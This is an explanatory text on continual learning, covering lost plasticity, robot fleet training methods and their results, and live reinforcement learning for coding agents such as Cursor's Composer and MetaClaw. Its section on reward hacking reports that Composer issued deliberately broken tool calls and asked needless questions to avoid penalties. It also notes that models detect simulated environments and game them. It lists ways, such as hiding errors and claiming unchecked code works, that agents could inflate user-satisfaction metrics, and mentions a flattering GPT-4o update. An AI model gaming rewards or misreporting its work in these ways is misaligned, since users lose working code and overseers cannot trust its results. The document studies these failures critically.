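Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new tasks. Pan and colleagues describe this loss as a crucial concern in deep reinforcement learning. It is harder to notice than forgetting because the agent may still perform its current task well and fail to improve only when conditions change.

The rectified linear unit, a common component of neural networks, shows how this can happen. It outputs $\max(0,wx+b)$, where $x$ is its input and $w$ and $b$ are adjustable weights. Suppose $x$ is always between 0 and 1, $w$ is 1, and a large update lowers $b$ from 0.5 to −1.5. Now $wx+b$ is at most −0.5, so the unit outputs 0 for every input. Its gradient is also 0, so further training can't change $w$ or $b$, however large the network's errors are, and the unit can recover only if its inputs change.

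Suppose, for illustration, that each unit in a network had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck during each task. Only 37% of the units would still be able to learn after 1,000 tasks. If an engineer looked for stuck units after each task and gave them new random input weights, about 99.9% of the units would be available for the next task. Setting the output weights of the reset units to zero would keep the reset from disturbing existing skills, and those weights could then grow as the units became useful. Resets would not repair every cause of lost plasticity. For example, if a network's weights have grown very large, ordinary gradient steps may change its behaviour too little.

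Returning to the original meta-trained weights avoids this gradual damage. The six-legged robot returned to them at every step, and MOLe starts each new model from them. But the crawler's tests covered only a few periods of 500 steps, which is probably too short to show whether MOLe's older models would stay adaptable over months of updates.

An operator can check for lost plasticity by training two copies of a policy on the same unfamiliar task, one starting from the current weights and one from the original weights. If the current version learns more slowly across several such tasks, continued updating has probably made it less adaptable, even if its scores on familiar tasks are still rising.

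## Training one shared policy from the experience of many robots

A robot that stores a model for each condition, as in MOLe, has models only for conditions it has encountered itself. Fleet learning removes this limit by pooling experience across robots, so data from one robot's failure can improve the behaviour of the others.

### From execution to a new version

Fleet systems differ in detail but repeat the same steps:

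1. Each robot works with the current policy and records its camera images, joint readings and actions.
2. At the end of an attempt, a person or a program labels it a success or a failure.
3. The robot uploads the recorded episode to a shared store.
4. A central training program, the learner, draws examples from the store and updates the policy's weights.
5. The learner publishes a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and the robots switch to it.

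Google ran an early loop of this type on mobile robots, training them for the single task of sorting waste in office buildings (Herzog et al., 2023). Wang et al. (May 2026) instead start from a pretrained vision-language-action model and train one policy for eight tasks.

The steps run in parallel, so robots never have to wait for one another, but they often use a slightly outdated version of the policy. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues found that a finished episode typically became available to the learner after 41 seconds, and that a new checkpoint took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

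*Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, describes a run with 96 robots. The researchers replayed the run's recorded timings under a rule that each update had to wait for one episode from every robot. The fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes, because one long attempt or pause would have held up all the other robots.

### Sharing episodes, gradients or weights

Both of these systems upload whole episodes, as does *SOP* (2026), an earlier training system for robot fleets. The learner can mix episodes with old data or compare one robot's failure with another's success, but the recordings are large. One phone-packaging attempt takes up 1.58 gigabytes (GB), and the 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute. That comes to roughly 5 gigabits a second, which fitted within the site's dedicated 30-gigabit link. A home robot uploading at 20 megabits a second would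 need over ten minutes to send one such episode.

The robots could instead compute gradients themselves and send those. They could also train for a while on their own data and send only the resulting weights. The standard method for combining such weights is federated averaging. Each robot $k$ starts from the shared weights, trains on its own $n_k$ examples, and returns its new weights $\theta_k$. A server then averages them, counting robots with more data more heavily:

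$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples. The table compares approximate uploads for one robot over a seven-hour day, for a model with 3 billion weights of 2 bytes each.

| What the robot uploads | Total upload | Who receives the images | Computing needed on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 episodes | 160 GB | The operator | None for training |
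| A gradient at each of 10,000 training steps | 60,000 GB | Nobody | Gradients for the whole model |
| Weights once an hour | 40 GB | Nobody | Full training |

Training only part of the model would reduce the size of gradient and weight uploads. During deployment, Wang and colleagues update only the part that generates movements, which has about 300 million weights. A robot could upload these as 0.6 GB of data, instead of 6 GB for the whole model.

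Keeping images on the robot improves privacy but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a network's first layer computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ from two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.7, and the loss changes by 0.5 for each unit of the layer's output. The gradients are 0.10 for $w_1$, 0.35 for $w_2$ and 0.5 for $b$. Anyone who receives them can divide the first two by the third and recover both pixels exactly. Averaging over many images makes this much harder. Robots can also add noise to their updates, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

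Averaging weights can also give a worse policy than pooling the data. For example, if the two tasks from the explanation of MAML belong to different robots with equal amounts of data, one robot's best weight is 0 and the other's is 4, with a loss that rises three times as steeply. Training on the pooled data settles at a weight of 3, where the mean loss is 3. If each robot instead trains to the end on its own data, they reach weights of 0 and 4, and the average weight, 2, has a mean loss of 4. Averaging after every gradient step would avoid this error, but it requires the most communication.

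No shared weight suits both robots in this example, and real robots of the same model also differ. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most of theirs. An operator could let each robot adapt the shared policy through memory or, as OCCAM does, keep a few weights of its own.

### Learning from corrections and from outcomes

Researchers often compare new fleet methods with two older ones, HG-DAgger and RECAP. In HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation), a person watches the robot, takes control when it is about to fail, and then hands control back. The policy learns to imitate these corrections, so it learns how to act in situations caused by its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely include.

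RECAP also learns from how attempts turn out. A network $V$ estimates how well an attempt is going, and the advantage of the next $H$ actions measures whether they went better than expected:

$$A=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}r_{t+i}+V(s_{t+H})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every video frame, and $V$ is minus the predicted number of frames remaining. If the prediction falls from 300 to 250 over 30 frames, the advantage is $-30-250+300=20$, so the actions in those frames saved 20 frames. RECAP marks the actions with the highest advantages as "good", along with all human corrections, and trains the policy to produce actions that match a given mark. When the policy runs on the robot, it is always given the "good" mark.

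*SOP* tested two methods, HG-DAgger and RECAP, each in a continuous loop of data collection and training. Ten robots trained one policy for three hours on restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. With HG-DAgger, success rates reached 94% to 98% across the three groups of tasks. Both methods worked better in the loop than when training came after data collection, probably because the data then matched the current policy's mistakes. HG-DAgger did better than RECAP, particularly on groceries, where a value network has to estimate progress with a wide range of objects.

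A comparison with extra demonstrations also suggests that fresh corrections are valuable. *SOP* reports results for a model that had received half of the usual pretraining data. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 58% to 61%, while three hours of online training with corrections raised it from 57% to 80%. The difference is large, even though the three hours are clock time and several robots working at once would have produced more than three hours of data. About 70% of the grocery items in the tests also tended to appear during the online training, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar items.

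### Learning While Deploying: estimating the value of an action

Imitating corrections makes little use of failures that nobody corrected. Learning While Deploying, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to learn from those failures too. Four of its eight tasks involve restocking groceries. The other four, which usually take three to five minutes each, are making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes.

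An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The policy plans in chunks of 30 actions, or one second of movement. A network called the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward after carrying out chunk $a$ in state $s$. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9999, so faster success is worth more. A success two minutes away is worth about 0.70, and one four minutes away is worth about 0.49.

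To train the critic, the learner needs to know how good the next state is. It could search for the action with the highest estimated value, but the critic is often wrong about actions that no robot has tried, and the search would tend to select its overestimates. This is the same selection effect that makes policies look too good in a faulty simulator. Wang and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the distribution of values among the actions recorded in each state. They then use a quantile of that distribution, the value that a fraction $\tau$ of the recorded actions do not exceed:

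$$y=r+\gamma^{H}\,\text{Quantile}_{\tau}\big(V(s_{t+H})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward during the chunk, $\gamma$ is the discount of 0.9999, $H$ is 30, and $V(s_{t+H})$ is the predicted distribution in the next state. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target $y$.

Suppose that seven out of ten recorded chunks in some state have a value of 0.2 and the other three have a value of 0.9, perhaps because those three approached a cup from a better side. The average is 0.41, although no chunk has a value near that. The quantile is 0.2 with $\tau=0.5$, but with $\tau=0.8$ it is 0.9, which reflects the better approach that some robots have already shown is possible.

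The level of optimism depends on how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\tau=\tau_{\text{base}}-0.3\,\mathcal{H}$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution, scaled to be 0 when all the probability lies on one value and 1 when it is spread evenly. $\tau$ is also kept within preset limits. $\tau_{\text{base}}$ is 0.6 in the offline stage, which uses only stored data, and 0.9 during online training on the fleet. In the cup example, the entropy is about 0.12 with the network's 201 possible values. This makes $\tau$ about 0.57 offline and 0.87 online, so the estimate for the state is 0.2 offline and 0.9 online.

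The success signal comes only at the end of an attempt, and a four-minute attempt contains about 240 chunks. A target that looks one chunk ahead passes that signal back only one chunk at a time, so for long tasks the offline targets look ten chunks ahead. During online training, the targets look only one chunk ahead, partly because a longer stretch might mix the policy's actions with a human correction.

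### Turning the estimates into a better policy

The new policy should prefer actions that the critic rates highly, but it shouldn't stray too far from what the original policy $\pi_\beta$ would do. Wang and colleagues aim for

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\beta}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the critic's ratings count. They set it to 2. If the original policy is equally likely to choose two chunks with values of 0.9 and 0.2, the new one will choose the better chunk about 1.4 times as often as the other. This is a mild preference, but the policy applies it at every chunk of a long task.

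The policy starts from random numbers and gradually changes them into a sensible movement, rather than listing possible chunks and assigning probabilities to them. A network $f$ gives the velocity of this change at each stage $w$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the finished chunk. Training could trace the critic's rating back through all the stages at once, but this takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

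Adjoint matching breaks the problem into separate corrections. It runs the original policy, calculates how to change the finished chunk to raise the critic's rating, and converts this into a signal $\tilde g_w$ for every stage. If training fits these signals perfectly, the new velocity is

$$f_{\theta}=f_{\beta}-\tfrac12\sigma_w^{2}\,\tilde g_w,\qquad \tilde g_1=-\nabla_a Q(s,a)/\lambda$$

Here $f_\beta$ is the original velocity and $\sigma_w$ is a fixed schedule for the size of the correction. The two minus signs cancel, so the correction points towards actions with higher value. The network learns each correction as an ordinary prediction problem.

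### Why old and new data go together

Before deployment, Wang and colleagues had 652.5 hours of stored data. Just over half were expert demonstrations, and the rest came from earlier policies and from people deliberately exploring mistakes. Running 16 robots for four hours added about 60 robot-hours. The learner draws about half of its examples from the new data and half from the stored data, so by the end of the run it uses an hour of new data about 11 times as often as an hour of old data. If it sampled all recordings equally, new data would make up only 8% of its examples, and it would respond slowly to current failures. Using only new data would leave it with few examples of some situations and a greater risk of forgetting.

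*SOP* adjusts the mixture for each task. If $l_{\text{on}}$ and $l_{\text{off}}$ are the recent average losses on new and old data, the share of new data is

$$\omega=\frac{e^{\alpha l_{\text{on}}}}{e^{\alpha l_{\text{on}}}+e^{l_{\text{off}}}}$$

where $\alpha>1$ favours new data. With $\alpha=1.5$ and losses of 1.0 on new data and 0.5 on old, new data would make up 73% of the examples. The share always stays between 20% and 80%, and every task receives the same number of examples, so a task with many robots can't crowd out the others.

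### Results on long tasks

Wang and colleagues divide each long task into five to eight steps. A step scores 1 if the robot completes it properly, 0.5 if it needs one retry or makes a minor mistake, and 0 if it fails. The grocery scores are ordinary success rates.

| Training | New robot data | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | None | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | About 60 hours | 0.73 | 0.85 |
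| RECAP | About 120 hours | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before online training | None | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after online training | About 60 hours | 0.91 | 0.95 |

On a seven-step task, a step score of 0.91 means that the average attempt loses 0.63 points, not that 91% of attempts complete the task. Every attempt might have finished with one or two imperfect steps, or 63% of attempts might have failed one step outright. The results omit the number of trials for the long tasks, so it is hard to tell how precise the scores are.

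More data alone probably doesn't explain the gain from 0.79 to 0.91. HG-DAgger used about as much new data as Learning While Deploying but improved on imitation by only 0.05, and RECAP used twice as much and improved by 0.09. However, the methods started from different policies, and the one Learning While Deploying started from had already learned from stored failures that imitation can't use. Learning While Deploying also shortened the average long attempt by about 24 seconds compared with imitation.

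Wang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates a single number for each state instead of a distribution. After online training, it scored 0.78 on long tasks, far below the 0.91 scored with a distribution. Much of the distribution's benefit may come from adjusting the quantile, which sets the level of optimism. Before online training, the single-number version and a distribution with a fixed quantile both averaged 0.84 over all eight tasks. Adjusting the quantile raised the distribution's average to 0.88. The researchers did not repeat the fixed-quantile test online.

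### Letting failures choose what to imitate

Collective Experience Learning, the approach in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, trains the policy to imitate successful attempts and uses failures to choose which parts to practise most. It does not use a critic.

When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar sequences. A successful attempt may pass through the same situation at a different speed, so each step forward in the failed sequence can match one or two steps in the successful one. The software chooses the alignment with the smallest average difference.

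It selects the ten best matches and extends each by one second in both directions, so that they include the actions leading into and out of the difficult moment. The learner then changes the priority $w$ of every successful action chunk:

$$w\leftarrow0.88\,w+\text{fraction of the chunk inside a match}$$

A new chunk has a priority of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if the chunk lies fully inside a match and falls to 0.44 if it is unmatched. The learner then uses the matched chunk more than three times as often as the unmatched one. If the matched chunk is no longer retrieved in response to failures, its priority gradually falls.

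*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses a simple model to show why this can help. Suppose a task consists of independent stages, and stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$. The benefit of a small update on a successful example from stage $k$ is then proportional to $\phi_k^2$. An example from a stage that fails 30% of the time gives 36 times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. Real stages aren't independent, and a similar image doesn't guarantee that the matched action would have prevented the failure. The method also has nothing useful to retrieve if no robot has succeeded in a comparable situation.

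The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, starting from policies already trained on human demonstrations and HG-DAgger corrections. They tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success at the start | Success after fleet training | People operating the robots remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
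| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

Testing on robots not used in training strengthens this experiment, because a policy could otherwise do well by fitting the quirks of the training robots. However, the test robots were the same model. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because remote control is awkward and the six operators varied widely, with individual success rates on phone packaging ranging from 25% to 95%.

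RECAP averaged about 86% on the same tasks, and on phone packaging it fell to 75.0%, below the starting policy. But RECAP had only one round of training there, with 458 new attempts, while the 96-robot run produced 9,834, so these results don't show which method would learn more from the same data.

A test with 16 robots on phone packaging isolates the effect of using failures to select examples. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, and the full method raised this to 86.7%. When the learner sampled evenly from successful attempts instead, success fell below the starting rate, to 64.2%. Training a policy on its own successes can therefore make it worse, perhaps because most of them contain little about the difficult moments. Keeping the selection but leaving out the extra second on either side of each match lowered success further, to 57.5%.

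The same test varied how often the learner sent out new weights. Sending them every 500 training steps gave the 86.7% result, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. The test used only one trained policy per setting, so some of the difference may be chance. Robots that receive updates rarely keep collecting data about mistakes the learner may already have fixed, while very frequent updates replace each version before it has produced much experience. The best interval depends on the method, since Wang and colleagues sent updates every 50 steps and still got good results.

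### What more robots add

The size of the fleet had a large effect on phone packaging.

| Robots in training | Success on phone packaging |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Training on the shared experience of eight or fewer robots made the policy worse than it was at the start, so an operator with a small fleet can't assume that sharing experience will help.

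Every robot in these runs worked for about the same time, so 96 robots supplied about 24 times as much data as 4. Larger fleets also had more training computers, each able to hold 350,000 frames, or about 100 phone-packaging attempts, so training could draw on many more successes. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from having different robots. The researchers could test this by running 16 robots for six times as long and comparing the result with that of 96.

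Variety in the training data seems to matter. When the researchers used HG-DAgger to improve stool assembly, success on the test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7% with one robot, but rose to 80.0% with four. The single-robot policy had probably overfitted to one machine and one operator's habits, though it also had less data than the others.

*SOP* allows a different comparison, because it reports how long each fleet took to reach 80% success on restocking groceries.

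| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Time to reach 80% | Total robot time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes | 253 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes | 287 minutes |

In *SOP*, four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, but used about 65% more total robot time to reach the same level. *SOP* describes this as near-linear scaling, although each hour of robot work contributed less in the larger fleet. Perhaps the robots often recorded the same mistakes before the next update arrived.

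### The work that people still did

Fleet learning reduces human work but doesn't eliminate it. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people first demonstrated the tasks and then corrected the robots with HG-DAgger. The corrections raised mean success by 44.7 percentage points, from 36.3% to 81.0%, and later learning without corrections added another 16.3 points. People controlled the robots for 58% of the frames in the phone-packaging data from the correction stage.

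After that, nobody supplied new actions, but operators labelled every attempt, reset the objects and watched for danger. This work grows with the fleet. If one person needs a minute to label an attempt and prepare the next, a fleet that finishes 24 attempts a minute needs 24 people. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time outside the lunch break, and resets probably accounted for most of the lost time. Automatic success detection would help with the labels, but a person or machine would still have to reset the objects, for example by unpacking the phones.

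Faults took up much less time, just 1.3% of total robot time, even though one interrupted part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The causes included lost network connections, full computer memory, flat batteries and faulty joints. Little time was lost because the system restarted only the affected robots while the others carried on.

In this system, the policy runs on cloud computers that receive the robot's images and send back actions, so a robot's control program can crash while the cloud is still calculating its next movement. When this happens, the system starts a new program for the same robot and discards the unfinished episode, which has not yet left the site. The new program rejects the late reply because it carries the old program's identity. Without this check, the robot might carry out a movement meant for a different position, and the learner might pair that movement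 with the wrong image.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if every fault stopped the whole fleet. With $N$ robots, $\lambda$ faults per robot per hour and a restart that takes $t$ hours, the share of time left for work is

$$\frac{1}{1+N\lambda t}$$

At the observed fault rate, if each fault forced a five-minute restart of the whole fleet, 96 robots would run 81% of the time, but 1,024 would run only 29%. Restarting robots individually should keep lost time near 1.3% at any fleet size, if the fault rate per robot stays the same. A failure of the cloud computers or the network link would still stop every robot.

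### Company claims and measured results

All three fleet projects used robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot, which also took part in the projects. The success rates come from prepared trials in which staff arranged the objects and scored the results. They are good evidence that training on pooled experience improved these policies on these tasks. In a shop or a household, the objects would be less predictable and there would probably be nobody to reset them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account for safety.

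*SOP* claims that robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse, which is closer to commercial use. But its success rates were measured in separate short trials, and its figures for attempts per hour leave out the time people spent on resets. A business would need to count that time when working out whether the robots save labour.

Car companies can collect driving data on a far larger scale, and a bigger fleet plausibly helps them find rare situations. A falling accident rate from one software release to the next would not prove this, because the new release may also have a different network, better sensors or tighter rules about where the car may drive. A company could test the claim by training one copy of a network on all of its fleet data and another on a quarter of it, then comparing the two under the same conditions.

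Driving data also lacks the clean labels that the robot experiments relied on. When a driver takes over, the recording may contain a useful correction, like those in HG-DAgger. But the driver may just have wanted to change lanes sooner. If every takeover is treated as a mistake by the car, the car will learn to avoid behaviour that was safe.

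## Updating software agents from live use

A coding assistant can collect experience faster than any robot fleet, since it runs on thousands of computers at once and nobody has to reset objects after each attempt. Its developers still face a similar transfer problem. They can reproduce most of what the assistant works with, such as files, test programs and a command line, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to reproduce.

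The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, has described two systems that learn from the editor's users. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Both descriptions predate these changes.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that simulated training works well for coding because a computer is much easier to simulate accurately than a robot's surroundings. Developers can also train a model to play the user, but its errors create a new mismatch between training and real use. For example, a simulated user might answer five questions in a row when a real one would have given up after two. Benchmarks have a similar weakness. When Cursor announced a later version of its coding agent in May 2026, it said that existing benchmarks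 do not capture communication style well, although style matters in real use.

### Tab: deciding when to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It runs after every keystroke or cursor movement and handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is better to show nothing when the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit.

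Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a policy that maximises reward will show only suggestions with at least that chance. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

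A separate filter could do the same job. Jain cites Parth Thakkar's finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used one in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model so that the decision to show a suggestion could draw on what the network had learned about code.

The training uses a policy gradient:

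$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model chooses suggestion $a$ for code $s$, and $R$ is the reward. The update changes the probability of each recorded suggestion in proportion to its reward. The average is correct only for on-policy data, meaning suggestions from the version being trained.

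Training on data from an older version of a model can make an update favour the worse action. Suppose users accept suggestion A 75% of the time and suggestion B 65% of the time, for average rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and the current model chooses each equally often. In 100 fresh examples, A's rewards add up to 25 and B's to 20, so the update favours A, the better suggestion. But if the data come from an older version that chose A only 20 times in 100, A's rewards add up to 10 and B's to 32, so the update favours B. Engineers can correct for this by giving more weight to actions that the old version chose less often than the current model does, but the correction gets noisier as the two versions differ more.

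Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. With an old acceptance rate of 30%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed.

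### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor updates it from live use:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards.
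3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is still noisy and that progress requires large batches. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

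Live use gives a noisy learning signal partly because each user's request gets only one attempt. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explains that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them. This helps to distinguish poor work from a hard task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 90% success rate and the other half have a 20% success rate. With many attempts at each task, training can compare every result with that task's own success rate. With one attempt each, it might have only the overall average of 55% to use instead. The variance of the learning signal then roughly doubles, so training needs about twice as many examples for the same precision.

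Live training has other drawbacks. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same conversation that processors stand idle for long periods because the data must be on-policy. Failed experiments also reach paying customers. Cursor therefore starts in simulation, where it teaches the model to reason and use tools. Live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

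Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. Agent edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or confidence intervals.

The first two changes are small. If 70% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 71.6% did afterwards. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly 13,000 independent edits in each group, which should be easy to collect with Cursor's traffic. Chance is therefore a smaller concern than the choice of measures. Cursor probably trains on signals much like the ones it reports here, so the results show that training raised those signals, but they are weaker evidence that the software got better.

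Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge finished work. Cassano expects the update cycle will have to lengthen too.

### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving the purpose behind it. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

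The first case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when requests are ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the editing rate would have dropped steeply.

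The table shows why both behaviours paid. The rewards are invented, with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

| Response | Expected reward at first | Expected reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a task with an 80% chance of success | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attempt a task with a 20% chance of success | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Make a broken tool call | 0 (example discarded) | −1 |
| Ask about an ambiguous request | 0 | 0 |
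| Ask about a clear request | 0 | −0.8 |

At first, a broken call or a question was better than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though discarded examples don't directly raise their probability.

Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. It fixed the second by changing the reward so that the editing rate stabilised, but has not published the new formula. The penalty of −0.8 for needless questions is one possible fix, but it would require a reliable way to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones, and the model could learn to exploit any mistakes in that too.

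Discarding examples can also make the training score misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks have an 80% chance of success and 30 have a 20% chance, and the reward is 1 for success and -1 for failure. If the model attempts them all, it completes 62 on average, for a mean reward of 0.24. If it makes broken calls on the 30 hard tasks, those examples are discarded. It then completes only 56 on average, but the mean reward on the remaining examples rises to 0.60.

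The repaired rewards in the table favour attempting any clear task with more than a 10% chance of success. But for a change to a payment system, an honest "I can't do this" may be much better than a bad edit. Setting the reward for that admission at −0.4 would favour an attempt only when the chance of success is above 30%.

### Whether real users expose the problem

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack helps reveal a problem to fix.

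Cassano says that models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Tricks that depend on flaws in the simulation should stop working in a real project.

However, neither Composer case shows that users' objections are enough. Users who received broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but this couldn't affect the reward because Cursor had discarded those examples. Monitoring revealed the clarifying-question problem, and engineers can also monitor editing rates in simulated training. They can catch cheating there in other ways too. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor used "agentic monitoring tools" to find reward hacking on Composer 2.5's artificial training tasks.

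Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. This is correct, but the reward may not capture what users want. Users can respond well to something that harms them, especially if the harm appears later. Each measure in Cursor's A/B test could improve even if a change harmed users.

| Measure | A harmful way to improve it | Why the user might not object |
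|---|---|---|
| More edits persist | Hide an error message without fixing its cause | The program appears to work |
| Fewer dissatisfied follow-ups | Claim that the code works without checking it | The user believes the claim, or gives up on the product without complaining |
| Lower latency | Skip tests | The answer arrives sooner, and the bug appears later |

Cursor has not reported any of these behaviours in Composer. But a security flaw might take months to cause damage, long after a user has accepted the edit and training has rewarded it. Collecting responses from more users wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them make. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

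Cursor could check for delayed harm by having experienced programmers review a sample of edits several weeks after users accepted them. It would have to keep the reviewers' scores out of the reward, because training on them would make them less useful as an independent check.

### MetaClaw: written skills and idle-time training

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a user's computer and connects to messaging services. The system learns quickly by adding written instructions and more slowly by changing the model's weights.

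The instructions, called skills, are short notes on how to do something. Before each task, the software searches a library for relevant skills and adds them to the model's prompt. After enough failures, another language model reads the failed conversations and writes new skills, which take effect from the next task. In one test, a failure on the second simulated workday led to a skill for backing up every file before changing it. On day 19, the agent followed this skill and made a backup that the same model had omitted when run without skills.

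The slower process is reinforcement learning. A separate model scores the agent's work, and a cloud service trains a small set of added weights. Installing them briefly interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw trains only when the user seems to be away. It assumes this during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. If the user comes back, training pauses and resumes later.

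New skills make some of the old training data misleading. Suppose the agent fails because it did not make a backup, and MetaClaw then adds a skill instructing it to make one. Training on the recorded failure would penalise the model for a mistake that the new skill has already corrected. MetaClaw therefore labels every record with the version of the skill library in use at the time. Failures go to the skill writer, and only records from after a skill change are eligible for weight training.

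Xia and colleagues are inconsistent about how long those records last. In one passage, the training store accumulates data from several versions of the library. In another passage and in their pseudocode, the system deletes all older records whenever the library changes. If skills changed every 20 tasks and training needed 32 records, weight training would never start under the second rule.

MetaClaw is closer to meta-learning than Composer, because its weight training rewards the model for performing well with its newly added skills. However, MetaClaw does not train the skill writer, a language model with a fixed prompt, so the outer loop improves how the agent uses its lessons but not how it extracts them from failures.

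### Results and limits of MetaClaw

Xia and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require the agent to produce a file that passes automatic checks. The first part covers 30 days of increasing difficulty. The second covers 14 days and gradually introduces five unstated rules, such as a fixed format for dates. In the table, accuracy is the mean score per question, and files passed is the share of file tasks that met every check.

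| Model and method | Accuracy, part 1 | Files passed, part 1 | Accuracy, part 2 | Files passed, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
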